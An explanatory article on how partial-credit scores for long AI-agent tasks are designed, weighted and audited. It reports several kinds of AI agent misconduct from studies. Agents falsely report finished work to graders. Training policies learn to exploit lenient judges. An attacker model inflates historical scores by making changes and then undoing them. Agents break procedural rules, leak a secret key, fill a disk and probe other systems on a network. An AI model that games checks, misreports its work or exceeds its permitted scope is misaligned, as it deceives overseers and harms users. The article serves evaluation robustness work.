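# Scoring unfinished agent work with checkpoints, rubrics and test fractions

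## What partial credit measures and where it is used

Partial credit is a score between zero and full marks for a task that an AI agent did not complete. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. The simplest way to grade an agent is with a binary score, which is one if the work meets every requirement and zero otherwise. The average of that score over a set of tasks is the completion rate.

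A binary score loses little on a task of three or four steps, but on a task of several hundred it gives the same zero to an agent that never started and one that missed only the last click. For this reason, *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) added partial scores to its benchmark of long desktop tasks. Other benchmarks had already used partial scores. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lists AgentBoard, which counts human-written subgoals; WebCanvas, which scores the key states a web agent reaches; and Odysseys, which splits long web tasks into graded items, a method that agrees with human graders more closely than a single overall verdict does.

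Most of these schemes are variants of counting checkpoints, taking the fraction of tests passed, or grading against a rubric. A small office task shows how these three methods differ.

### One office task and two failed attempts

Suppose a manager asks an agent to export the report of unpaid March invoices, email it to the head of finance, and move last month's copy to the archive. The task's designer sets five checkpoints in advance, each a yes/no condition that marks a piece of the task as done.

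1. The reports folder holds a new export in the requested format.
2. The export lists the unpaid March invoices and no others.
3. The agent's account has sent an email with the new export attached.
4. The head of finance is the only recipient of that email.
5. Last month's copy is in the archive and no longer in the reports folder.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it did and observed, such as opening a folder, setting a filter, looking up an address and writing a closing message. Papers also call it a trace or a transcript, and the usual word in training is rollout. The final state is the condition of the files, databases and services when the agent stops. An agent can report something in its trajectory that isn't true of the final state. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with "Your flight has been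 booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

A verifier is a program that grades work by running checks or tests. A judge is a language model that decides whether work meets a written criterion. Anthropic describes grading programs as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Language models can grade free-form work, but their verdicts vary between runs and people need to calibrate them. A verifier can settle all five office checkpoints, but a judge has to decide whether the covering email explains the attachment clearly.

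Two different attempts at this task would both get a binary score of zero. In the idle attempt, the agent opens the reports folder and stops. In the near miss, it exports the right invoices and sends them to the right person but never touches last month's copy, and it still closes with the message "Report sent and old copy archived." Anthropic argues for partial credit with a similar pair, in which a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done meaningfully better than one that fails immediately.

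### Scoring the near miss three ways

Under the checkpoint scheme, the near miss scores 0.8 because a verifier finds four of the five conditions true, and the idle attempt scores 0. The designer defines what counts as progress, and a program checks whether it happened. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses this scheme for 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, with more points for more important checkpoints. For one engineering task, the evaluator programs look for a copied code repository, a built binary and a running server. Most of the evaluators are short deterministic programs that examine the environment or the trajectory, but a judge assesses unstructured deliverables. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) applies the design to finance, with three to five checkpoints per task. Its evaluators run only after the agent has stopped, and by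 default they ignore the order of the agent's actions.

A test fraction is the number of automated tests that the work passes divided by the number run. It comes most naturally to programming, where a test suite often exists already, but tests can examine files and accounts too. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores, grades agents with tests of the final state. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, write the score for M tests as

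score = (1/M) × (number of tests passed),

and the all-or-nothing alternative as 1 if that number equals M and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the office task has twelve tests: five on the contents of the export, three on the email, two on the archive, and two that confirm the agent changed no other file and sent no other message. The near miss passes ten of the twelve and scores 0.83. The idle attempt passes only the last two, because it changed no files and sent no messages, and scores 0.17. The export counts for more than the archive only because it has more tests.

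A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria. One for the office task might give three points for the right invoices, three for the right recipient, two for archiving the old copy, one for a covering email that explains the attachment, and one for looking up the address in the staff directory. A judge reads the evidence and marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the near miss sent its email with no explanation, it would lose one point for the email and two for archiving, and score 0.7. But a judge that accepts the closing message without opening the archive will award the two archiving points, for a score of 0.9.

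The score from a rubric depends heavily on what the judge can see. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe an assistant that replied "Done—report updated" after a budgeting task. The saved report put the user's Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Only a comparison of the final state with the trajectory exposes the error. The researchers tested five grading systems on 2,586 human-labelled criteria and used F1 to measure how well each system found the unmet ones. F1 is 1 when a system finds every unmet criterion and raises no false alarms. With the same underlying model, the system that read only the agent's response scored 0.65, one that also inspected the final state scored 0.92, and their own, which inspects state and trajectory and checks each claim against its source, scored 0.96.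 The systems also differ in design, so access does not account for the whole gap.

| Scheme | What the grader inspects | Who decides | Idle attempt | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary score | Here, the final state | Verifier | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoints | Final state, sometimes the trajectory | Verifier in most cases | 0 | 0.80 |
| Test fraction | Results of tests run on code or on the final state | Verifier | 0.17 | 0.83 |
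| Rubric | Any of the response, final state and trajectory | Judge | 0 | 0.70 |

*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, sets out what a partial score ought to do: give 0 for no relevant progress, give 1 for perfect work, and in between give credit ideally in proportion to how much is complete. The twelve office tests break the rule about zero. Some rubrics break it as well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that allows negative weights for undesirable properties and awards those points when the work avoids them:

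score = (weights of good criteria met + absolute weights of bad criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights).

Their own datasets contain only positive weights. But if the office rubric also had a criterion worth −5 for sending invoices outside the company, the idle attempt would earn five points out of fifteen.

It is harder to measure what proportion of the work an agent has completed. Archiving a file takes seconds, but it counts for a fifth of the checkpoint score because the designer listed five items. A score of 0.8 means that the attempt met 80 per cent of the criteria the designer chose.

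### Measuring an agent and training it

The same score can be used for both evaluation and training. OpenAI's graders, for example, return a grade from 0 to 1 for either use, though OpenAI is now withdrawing the feature.

When partial credit is used for measurement, the score describes an agent without changing it. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from a command line, uses one set of checks to report both the share of tasks in which the agent passed every required check and a weighted partial score. The partial score separates attempts that nearly succeeded from those that failed early, which helps show where an agent fails.

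Training uses the score to change the agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and the score of each attempt is its reward. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines the policy as the rule by which an agent chooses its actions; for a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. The advantage is how much better an attempt scored than a baseline. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a positive advantage leads the algorithm to make the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one less likely.

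Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, takes its baseline from the attempts themselves. The policy tries the same task several times, and the advantage of each attempt is

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If the policy tries the office task four times and reaches zero, one, two and four checkpoints, a binary reward gives all four attempts 0. Every attempt equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the algorithm learns nothing from the task, even though one attempt was only one checkpoint short of finishing. This is the sparse-reward problem. If the reward is the checkpoint score instead, the rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the advantages are about −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52. Training then makes the attempt that reached four checkpoints more likely and the one that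 reached none less likely.

However, the attempt that passed two checkpoints also has a positive advantage, and it may have satisfied checkpoints 1 and 3 by exporting every invoice on file without a filter and emailing them all to the wrong person. Pu and colleagues object to partial rewards for this reason, arguing that they can reinforce progress in the wrong direction.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 5 per cent and four attempts, that is 81 per cent. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a nine-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Every answer was wrong in 54.75 per cent of the groups and right in another 14.5 per cent, which leaves the algorithm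 equally little to compare. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives the example of programs for graphics chips, with a success rate of 6 per cent and groups of eight. By the same formula, about 61 per cent of those groups would give no signal. According to the paper, a partial reward for code that merely compiles raised the usable share of the training signal from near zero to about 44 per cent.

Partial credit is one of several remedies for groups of attempts that all fail and so give no training signal. Pu and colleagues prefer to make more attempts. At a 5 per cent success rate, going from eight attempts to 32 raises the chance of a group with both successes and failures from 34 to 81 per cent. Nie and colleagues kept the binary reward but replaced the group mean with a fixed baseline, so that every wrong answer received −1 even when all were wrong. With groups of four, their model then reached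 73.8 per cent on the test problems, against 28.4 per cent with the group mean. The missing signal therefore comes partly from the choice of baseline. But a fixed baseline helps little on tasks that the policy almost never solves. By their derivation, the average update from all-fail groups is proportional to how much a small change in the policy would alter its chance of success, which is close to zero on such tasks. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide also warns developers that a model with a 0 per cent success rate cannot bootstrap its way up. Models often start at that rate on long agent tasks, where the case for partial credit is strongest.

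Rubric scores can work as training rewards. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a run in which GLM 4.6, a large open model, was trained on them in a simulated customer-support setting called CoreCraft. After one pass through the training tasks, its score rose by 11.4 percentage points on CoreCraft tasks outside the training set and by 6.8 points on Toolathlon, a separate benchmark with quite different work such as managing servers. The Toolathlon gain is the better evidence, because a model that had only learned to satisfy one rubric would have been unlikely to improve there.

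### How a partial score comes to mislead

Reward hacking is raising the measured score without achieving what its designer meant it to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first formally defined it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected value of the true reward. They proved that, over all possible policies, a stand-in that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. A designer of partial credit therefore cannot expect to write a score that is safe under any amount of optimisation.

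Partial scores can also mislead without any hacking, and the fix depends on the fault. Sometimes the designer chose a bad check. If checkpoint 3 had required only an email with an attachment, an agent could have passed it by sending last month's file. The verifier would have applied the check correctly, so the remedy is to rewrite the check. An audit of *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route, where checking only the waypoints would also accept a driving route.

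In other cases the check is sound but the grader misapplies it, like the judge that accepts "old copy archived" without verifying it. Graders also reject correct answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95 per cent after Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the tasks and ran the model in a less restrictive software setup.

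During training, a policy can learn to exploit a bad check or a careless grader. If one attempt in four falsely claims to have archived the old copy and the judge accepts this, that attempt's reward rises, and so does its advantage. The algorithm then makes such claims more likely, and exploiting what was a rare mistake by the judge becomes the policy's normal behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues observed this kind of growth with a weak judge on medical questions. The share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. A grader's error rate on attempts from before training can therefore be a poor guide to its error rate afterwards. Correcting the grader fixes the next measurement at once, but a policy that has picked up the habit keeps it until further training removes it.

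## Writing checkpoints that credit only progress that lasts

To write checkpoints, a designer splits the task into parts, turns each part into a condition that a program or judge can observe, and allows other valid routes. The designer also decides whether to take evidence from the trajectory or the final state, and audits the result. The choice of evidence needs particular care because an agent can complete part of a task and later undo it, and some graders will still give credit for that part.

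### Turning a task into observable conditions

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) bases each task's checkpoints on a list of its input files, essential processing steps and deliverables. In one task, the agent must summarize a client's net worth. It earns one point for reading the client's assets and liabilities, one for computing the correct totals, and two for saving a one-line file with the figure in the client's folder. The verifier recomputes the figure from the inputs and rejects any extra text. The benchmark grades only what is visible from outside, such as a file, a chat message or a ticket's status, so no checkpoint covers how the agent parsed the data.

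The right number of checkpoints depends on the task. Milsom criticises The Agent Company for often using fewer than three per task, which hides whether an attempt failed at finding the data, computing the answer or delivering it. *OSWORLD 2.0* averages 27.25 checkpoints per task, but its tasks are long, with the median taking a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

A checkpoint should describe an outcome, because a checkpoint for clicking the Export button would penalise an agent that made the same export with a script. It should also be specific enough to exclude bad outcomes. In the office task, checkpoint 5 requires last month's copy to be in the archive and gone from the reports folder. If it only required the copy to be gone from the reports folder, an agent could pass by deleting the file. Every checkpoint should be false before the agent starts, or an agent that does nothing will earn credit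 for it.

Even a condition that meets these requirements can mark very little progress. An agent that opens the client's two files and stops earns a quarter of the points for the net-worth task, though it has produced nothing the client can use. Giving such a checkpoint a low weight reduces the credit for this. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, reviewers also check that each checkpoint marks meaningful progress and not a shallow intermediate state.

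Some conditions need a judge, such as whether an edited image meets its visual requirements. *OSWORLD 2.0* checks conditions with programs wherever possible and gives its judges yes/no items instead of open-ended grading. Judges decide 11.53 per cent of the total score and never more than half of the score on any task.

### Grading one known route from the trace

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark of ten capture-the-flag security exercises. The agent controls one virtual machine and tries to break into another, where a hidden string, the flag, proves that it succeeded. Hobbyists publish walkthroughs of these exercises, and the researchers turned each walkthrough into a sequence of yes/no checkpoints. Typical checkpoints are identifying a service on the target, recovering a password, opening a first command line there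 and gaining administrator rights. Each exercise has a single solution path, which its checkpoints follow, but an agent may use any tool to reach them.

Much of this progress is what the agent learns. An agent that identifies a service or finds a password may leave no evidence on either machine, and the researchers noticed that agents rarely saved intermediate results. The trace is therefore the natural place to look. Traces are too long for most judges to read, so DeepRed first has a model condense the trace into a step-by-step summary. A judge then reads the summary and marks each checkpoint as passed or failed.

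To test this pipeline, Al-Kaswan and colleagues had four people label 60 traces, with two raters per trace. A trace often took several hours at first, and just under an hour once the raters knew the exercises. The raters' mean pairwise agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for the whole panel, was 0.819. The best automatic combination, Gemini 3 Flash writing the summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging them, reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters. The same judge's kappa fell to 0.38 with summaries by GPT 4.1 Nano and to −0.26 with summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast. The other three judges also did worse than chance with Grok's summaries. A poor summary can leave out the technical evidence the judgment depends on, so anyone who copies this design has to validate the two models together.

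The researchers then ran ten models three times on each exercise. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35 per cent of checkpoints on average. Four others reached 20 to 22 per cent, and the weakest reached 5 per cent. In preliminary tests no agent had captured the final flag of any exercise, so a binary score would probably have distinguished these models poorly or not at all. In the traces, agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of at most 60 steps, then tended to get lost. A price limit excluded the most expensive models, so the 35 per cent result doesn't show what the best agents can do.

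This method's weakness is that it depends on the writeup, which may skip steps or describe only one of several workable routes. An agent that finds another route then gets no credit for real progress. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found no such case when grading manually. For exercises with several solutions, they recommend a separate sequence of checkpoints for each solution, which is practical only if the solutions are few and known.

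### Accepting other routes to the same result

A desktop task of several hundred actions can be completed in too many ways to list, so *OSWORLD 2.0* compares the final state with all the checkpoints, in no fixed order. An agent doing the office task can therefore archive last month's copy before it exports anything, and can move the file with a typed command or with the mouse.

Final-state checks also suit tasks whose requirements change. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, an agent fills in purchase orders while a manager sends new messages, first allowing an exception for one item and later raising the budget limit and changing the approved vendor. An order that was correct under the original rules may be wrong by the end, but a checkpoint awarded when the agent entered it would still give credit for it.

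Some checkpoints in the wealth-management benchmark do rely on the trajectory, so it handles alternative routes differently. To decide whether an agent read the inputs, a verifier may search the record of its actions for a keyword, which may be missing if the agent opened the file in an unexpected way. Milsom therefore uses a "make-good" rule for tasks that depend on a final product. If the final spreadsheet is correct, the agent also receives credit for reading the inputs, even if the keyword is missing.

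The rule infers the earlier steps from the result, so it is reliable only when the result is hard to reach without those steps. An agent is unlikely to guess a client's exact net worth without reading the accounts. But if the task required only a pass or fail verdict, an agent could guess correctly half the time, and the rule would credit it with reading files it never opened. The rule also gives no credit to an agent that read the inputs in an unusual way and stopped before reaching the result, even though partial credit matters most in that case.

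### Scoring an agent that undoes its own progress

Suppose the agent in the near miss had moved last month's copy to the archive, then moved it back while tidying up. A grader that searches the trajectory may award checkpoint 5 for the first move, but one that inspects the archive will not. Under historical credit, a checkpoint counts if it held at any time during the attempt, while under final-state credit it counts only if it still holds when the agent stops. A rollback is a step that reverses earlier progress.

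DeepRed in effect gives historical credit, since a milestone counts wherever it appears in the trace. This does little harm when the milestone is finding a password, because no later command can undo the discovery. But changes to files and records can be undone, and *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) measured how much extra credit an attacker can get by making such changes and then reversing them.

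Such a measurement has to rule out an innocent explanation. If a suspicious attempt scores higher than an honest one, it may simply have completed more of the task. The researchers therefore compared only pairs of attempts that a separate program had certified as ending with equal progress. For a task with m goal conditions, the program computes two lists of zeros and ones, called the state vector and the attribution vector. Their entries for condition j are

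state(j) = 1 if condition j holds at the end, otherwise 0;

attribution(j) = 1 if condition j holds at the end and the agent made the latest change that affects it, otherwise 0.

The attribution vector matters when others work in the same environment. If a colleague archives last month's copy while the agent is writing the email, the state entry for checkpoint 5 is 1 and the attribution entry is 0. This rule is based on the event log and doesn't settle who deserves credit in a broader sense.

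An honest attempt H and an adversarial attempt A form a valid pair only if both vectors match entry by entry. Equal averages are not enough. Two attempts may both end in the state (1, 1, 0), but if the agent caused only the first condition in one attempt and only the second in the other, the program rejects the pair. For pairs that pass, the researchers define

inflation = score of A − score of H.

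A score that depends only on the two vectors has zero inflation, because both attempts in a valid pair must receive the same score. A historical score, which computes progress after every step and keeps the maximum, can be inflated. Suppose H satisfies two of three conditions and stops at (1, 1, 0), while A satisfies all three, reverses the last step and also ends at (1, 1, 0). Final-state credit is 2/3 for both, but historical credit is 2/3 for H and 1 for A, because the certification fixes where the attempts end and doesn't limit how many conditions they satisfy along the way. A historical score also can never register a rollback, because adding steps to an attempt cannot lower the maximum it has already reached.

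To test how easily an attacker can exploit this, Yang and colleagues built a small simulated environment in which agents create, update, delete and restore records. They told a DeepSeek model to write sequences of actions that would maximise a named score, and gave it three tries at each of 18 held-out tasks. It produced valid matching attacks for 15. Historical credit scored these attacks 0.252 higher than the honest attempts on average (95 per cent interval 0.154 to 0.351). Ten of the 15 gained more than 0.10, and the largest gain was 0.6. The researchers also made rollbacks for the 14 tasks with fixed goals, and historical credit detected none of them.

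Two judges scored the same attempts. A DeepSeek judge worked from the public list of goal conditions, while a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge wrote its own checklist from the task instruction. Both resisted the attacks much better than the historical score, but the attacker had written those attacks against the historical score. When the attacker targeted each judge directly, the inflation roughly tripled.

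| Scorer | Mean inflation, attacks on historical credit | Mean inflation, attacks on this scorer | Rollbacks detected | Mean error on honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical credit | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0 of 14 | 0 |
| DeepSeek judge | 0.022 | 0.069 | 10 of 14 | 0.036 |
| Gemini judge with its own checklist | 0.017 | 0.048 | 12 of 14 | 0.041 |
| Final-state credit | 0 | 0 | 14 of 14 | 0 |
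| Binary score | 0 | Not tested | Not applicable | 0.540 |

The last column is the average gap between the score and the true share of conditions met. Historical credit made no errors on honest attempts, so a designer who tested it only on ordinary partial work would have found nothing wrong. The binary score could not be inflated, but it was off by more than half the scale because it gave zero to every unfinished attempt.

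The zeros for final-state credit are guaranteed by the experiment's design. Each condition this scorer checks corresponds exactly to one that the certifying program matched, so the two attempts in a pair had to receive the same score. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a final-state verifier would work if its checkpoints fit the task only loosely. Only the results for the two judges are empirical findings about rollbacks, and they rest on 14 cases.

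The environment has no network, no simultaneous users and no random failures, and the attacker had instructions to cheat. The results show how exploitable a historical score is, but they don't measure how often agents undo their own work unprompted. They also offer little evidence that tracking attribution helps. Adding it to the historical score left average inflation on the shared attacks unchanged at 0.252, and only four tasks tested attribution specifically.

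### Acts that the final state does not record

Final-state credit misses actions that matter in themselves but leave no lasting change. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading information, writing changes and communicating with the user. In its model, only writing changes the environment's state. An agent that skips an identity check or tells a customer about a nonexistent refund policy can therefore leave the same database as one that did everything properly.

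Cao and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and had GPT-5 check each conversation against the company's rules. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the attempts that τ-bench counted as successes contained a violation. The models had completed between 18 and 58 per cent of tasks on all four attempts. When the researchers disqualified attempts with violations, that fell to between 2 and 24 per cent and the ranking of the models changed. The exact figures depend on the judgements of GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested, although the researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand. Their review also found faults in τ-bench itself, including contradictory reward signals and tasks that did not allow for legitimate ways of completing them.

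A count of violations can also exaggerate the problem. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) finds at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 attempts (83 per cent) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ², a successor to τ-bench. But the most common violation across all of that model's attempts was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which the rules forbade. In another example, the agent added $248 and $259 without using the required calculator, and got the right answer. A designer who turned every such rule into a checkpoint would mark down work that the customer had no reason to complain about.

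The order of actions can matter too. Suppose the manager in the office task wants to approve the report before it goes out. One checkpoint requires a message asking for approval, and another requires the email to the head of finance. If the verifier ignores order, an agent that sends the report first and asks for approval afterwards will pass both. A correct final state also doesn't prove that nothing went wrong earlier. An agent could send the invoices to a stranger, delete that message from the sent folder and then email the right person, and a check of the folder would find only the correct email.

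Other harms do leave evidence, but in places that no checkpoint covers. *OSWORLD 2.0* runs eight separate safety checks on some tasks for this reason. In one case, an agent published a code repository with a secret access key in it. In another, the agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. A worse case occurred in DeepRed. When the researchers shut down the target machine during a live run, the agent began to scan the local network and probe other systems, which none of the milestones covered.

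Whether an unusual route is itself a fault depends on the task. *OSWORLD 2.0* examined 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agent bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them, for example by calling hidden programming interfaces or forcing an application to close. In about 14 per cent, it read application data that a user would not see. If the user wants only a finished spreadsheet, editing the file directly may be acceptable, and final-state scoring rightly allows it. But the user might object if the agent repeatedly closed an office program and ignored warnings about unsaved documents, and a designer who agrees has to write a separate check for that behaviour.

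It is therefore best to choose between trajectory and final state separately for each checkpoint. The final state is better evidence for results that the user needs to keep, such as a file or a booking. For a required act, such as asking for approval, the grader needs a record of the act and when it happened, preferably from a log that the agent cannot edit. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar mix of trusted state for lasting conditions, event logs for attribution and judges for ambiguous evidence. Cao and colleagues argue that points earned elsewhere should not compensate for a prohibited act, so their scheme disqualifies any attempt with a serious violation.

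### Auditing the checkpoints

Agents will find solutions that nobody expected, however careful the designer is. *OSWORLD 2.0* puts each task through three rounds of review. A coding agent first writes tests that run the scoring program on the expected solutions. Two people then complete the task independently and check that the instructions make it solvable and that the checkpoints cover the main work. Finally, several leading agents attempt the task, and the researchers read their trajectories to find gaps in the scoring.

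Reviewers look for checkpoints that give undeserved credit or withhold credit an agent has earned. Undeserved credit often comes from checking a condition that is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a waypoint check accepts a driving route when the user asked for a walking one. Agents may also get credit by altering files, browser storage or project metadata without doing what the user asked. To find these loopholes, the researchers search by hand, run adversarial tests written by coding agents, and examine the trajectories of real attempts.

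The opposite error is wrongly denying credit, for example when a rigid check rejects a correct answer over a harmless formatting difference. If the range of valid answers is limited, *OSWORLD 2.0* uses a more tolerant program or a judge with a narrow question. Otherwise, it makes the instruction more specific or drops the task. Fixing one error can easily cause the other, since a looser check lets in more wrong answers. It therefore makes sense to keep a set of correct and nearly correct final states and rerun the verifier on all of them after every change.

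*PartHackBench* suggests an easy addition to that set. A designer can take an attempt that satisfies four of the five office checkpoints, undo one of those four and confirm that the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The designer can also complete the fifth checkpoint in the original attempt, reverse it and confirm that the score is still 0.8. The verifier should score the untouched environment 0.

Audits continue after a benchmark's release. In *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab describes fixing more than 300 issues in the original OSWorld. Such repairs make old and new results hard to compare, and Epoch AI lists changes to the benchmark's data among the reasons why differences in OSWorld scores are hard to interpret. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore publishes every correction as a new release with its own fixed set of tasks, code and software images, and treats scores as comparable only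 within one release. Steel.dev already warns in its public results table, *osworld 2*, that the June and August 2026 releases differ in both tasks and grading.

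## Weighting checkpoints so that easy ones do not dominate

Even with sound checkpoints, a designer has to combine the passes and failures into one score. If most of the points are for easy work, an agent can score well without attempting the hard part. To prevent this, designers give some checkpoints more weight, make others compulsory or add a bonus for finishing.

### Two office attempts under eight formulas

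Suppose the office task now has three checkpoints, for the export, the email and the archive, which the designer splits into five, three and two steps. These ten steps are the twelve tests described earlier, minus the two that an idle agent passes. The near miss passes all eight export and email steps but neither archive step. In another attempt, the leak, the agent does the same work but also copies a supplier into the email. This attempt fails the step that requires the head of finance to be the only recipient, so it passes seven of the ten steps.

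In the weighted formulas, the export and the email are worth three points each and the archive is worth two. A partly finished checkpoint earns a proportional share of its points. In the two formulas that separate essential from secondary work, the export and the email are essential and the archive is secondary.

| Formula | Rule | Near miss | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 1 if every step passes, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
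| Whole checkpoints | Share of checkpoints with every step passed | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fractions of checkpoints | Share of steps passed in each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Pooled steps | Steps passed divided by all steps | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Weighted average | Points earned divided by all points | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Completion bonus | Half the weighted average, plus half for complete success | 0.38 | 0.31 |
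| Gate, then average | 0 if any essential checkpoint is incomplete, otherwise the average of the secondary ones | 0 | 0 |
| Average minus penalty | Average of the essential checkpoints, minus up to 0.3 for secondary failures | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The plain average appears twice because a designer can average over checkpoints or over steps. The same near miss scores from 0 to 0.80 depending on the formula, so a partial score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

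### Counting steps or whole checkpoints

The first four formulas come from Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, which introduces a benchmark called KNOWS. In its 110 tasks, an agent researches a subject on the web and builds a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. If a task has C checkpoints, and the agent passes k of the S steps in each one, then

whole checkpoints = (number of checkpoints where k = S) / C;

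fractions of checkpoints = (sum of k/S over all checkpoints) / C;

pooled steps = (sum of k) / (sum of S).

When steps are pooled, a checkpoint counts for more if the designer happened to divide it into more steps. In the office task, the archive checkpoint makes up a fifth of the pooled score, but a third of the score when each checkpoint counts equally.

The best agent on KNOWS was Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. It fully completed 2.7 per cent of tasks and 35.4 per cent of checkpoints, but scored 70.0 per cent with fractions of checkpoints and 64.7 per cent with pooled steps. All the agents scored lower overall with pooled steps than with fractions, because they tended to do worse on the checkpoints with more steps.

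The two lenient formulas can give a good score to practically unusable work. Gill and colleagues describe a slide deck by Comet that way because its layout is so muddled. It scored 0.54 by fractions of checkpoints and 0.59 by pooled steps, but only 0.14 by whole checkpoints. The choice of formula can also change which agent ranks higher. GPT-5.5, given a text outline of each page, completed 20.6 per cent of checkpoints, while Claude Opus 4.7, given the outline and screenshots, completed 16.7 per cent. By fractions of checkpoints, Opus was slightly ahead, at 42.5 per cent to 41.9.

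Counting whole checkpoints better shows how many parts of the work are finished, but it magnifies grading errors. If an evaluator wrongly fails 5 per cent of correct steps, it will reject about 19 per cent of perfect four-step checkpoints. This is a realistic concern for KNOWS, whose evaluators agreed with an expert on 82 of 100 sampled judgements.

### Weighting by importance or by difficulty

A weighted average lets the designer decide directly how much each part counts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, uses

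score = (sum of weight × result) / (sum of weights),

where each result lies between 0 and 1. The weights are equal by default, and the designers give the final goal more weight when a task needs it. A result can be a fraction if the target is a quantity, such as making a program run a certain amount faster.

In The Agent Company, Xu and colleagues set the weights by judgement. The server task described earlier gives one point for copying the code, three for building the program and two for getting the server to respond. The build earns the most because the agent has to change a configuration file to make it work. An agent that only copies the code gets a sixth of the points instead of the third it would get with equal weights. Someone who hadn't written the tasks then checked that the points were consistent across the benchmark.

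Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, calculate their weights from difficulty. Their agents deploy and repair computing infrastructure, and if a share p of all recorded attempts passes a check, then

weight = (1 − p) + 0.1.

Suppose 95 per cent of attempts pass each of seven checks and 15 per cent pass the eighth. Each easy check has a weight of 0.15, and the hard one has a weight of 0.95. An attempt that passes everything except the hard check scores 1.05/2.00, or about 0.53, compared with 0.875 under equal weights. Gao and colleagues report the same drop in their example.

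Giving more weight to checks that fewer attempts pass stops easy checks from dominating, but a check that few agents pass isn't necessarily important. One InfraBench task recreates a real incident at a university computing centre. Strong attempts passed 14 of its 15 checks and restored the service, but left the incident marked as open. Only one of 54 attempts closed it, so that check carries about half the weight. Fable 5, the model in the top-ranked configuration, therefore averages 0.50 on the task. An operator might not agree that closing the incident matters as much as the rest of the repair. A low pass rate can also come from an unclear instruction or a faulty check, and the formula would then give that check extra weight.

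The weights also depend on which agents took part. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated them once and froze them, so that new entries don't change the published scores.

### Requirements that other points cannot offset

A weighted average always lets an agent make up for one failure with successes elsewhere. A gate prevents this by setting the score to zero if the work fails a particular requirement. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web searches, arranges its criteria in a tree and marks each as critical or non-critical. The score of each parent in the tree is

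0 if any critical child scores below 1;

otherwise, the average of the non-critical children, or 1 if there are none.

For example, suppose a user asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, while each piece of furniture is non-critical and earns partial credit. Critical criteria earn no points because they usually describe basic constraints rather than progress. Some criteria are sequential, so an agent that finds the wrong research paper gets no credit for finding the first author's email address.

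The rule works less well when the critical criteria are the main work. In the office task, it gives the leak zero because the email checkpoint is incomplete. But it also gives the near miss zero, even though the agent completed both essential checkpoints, because the average covers only the archive, which the agent never touched.

*PPT-Eval* changed the rule because of cases like this. In one of its PowerPoint tasks, an agent had to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. It added the right circle but put it in the wrong place and didn't update the rest of the diagram. Gate-then-average would have given this attempt zero. The replacement formula gives credit for critical work and subtracts a limited penalty for other failures:

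score = max(0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average)).

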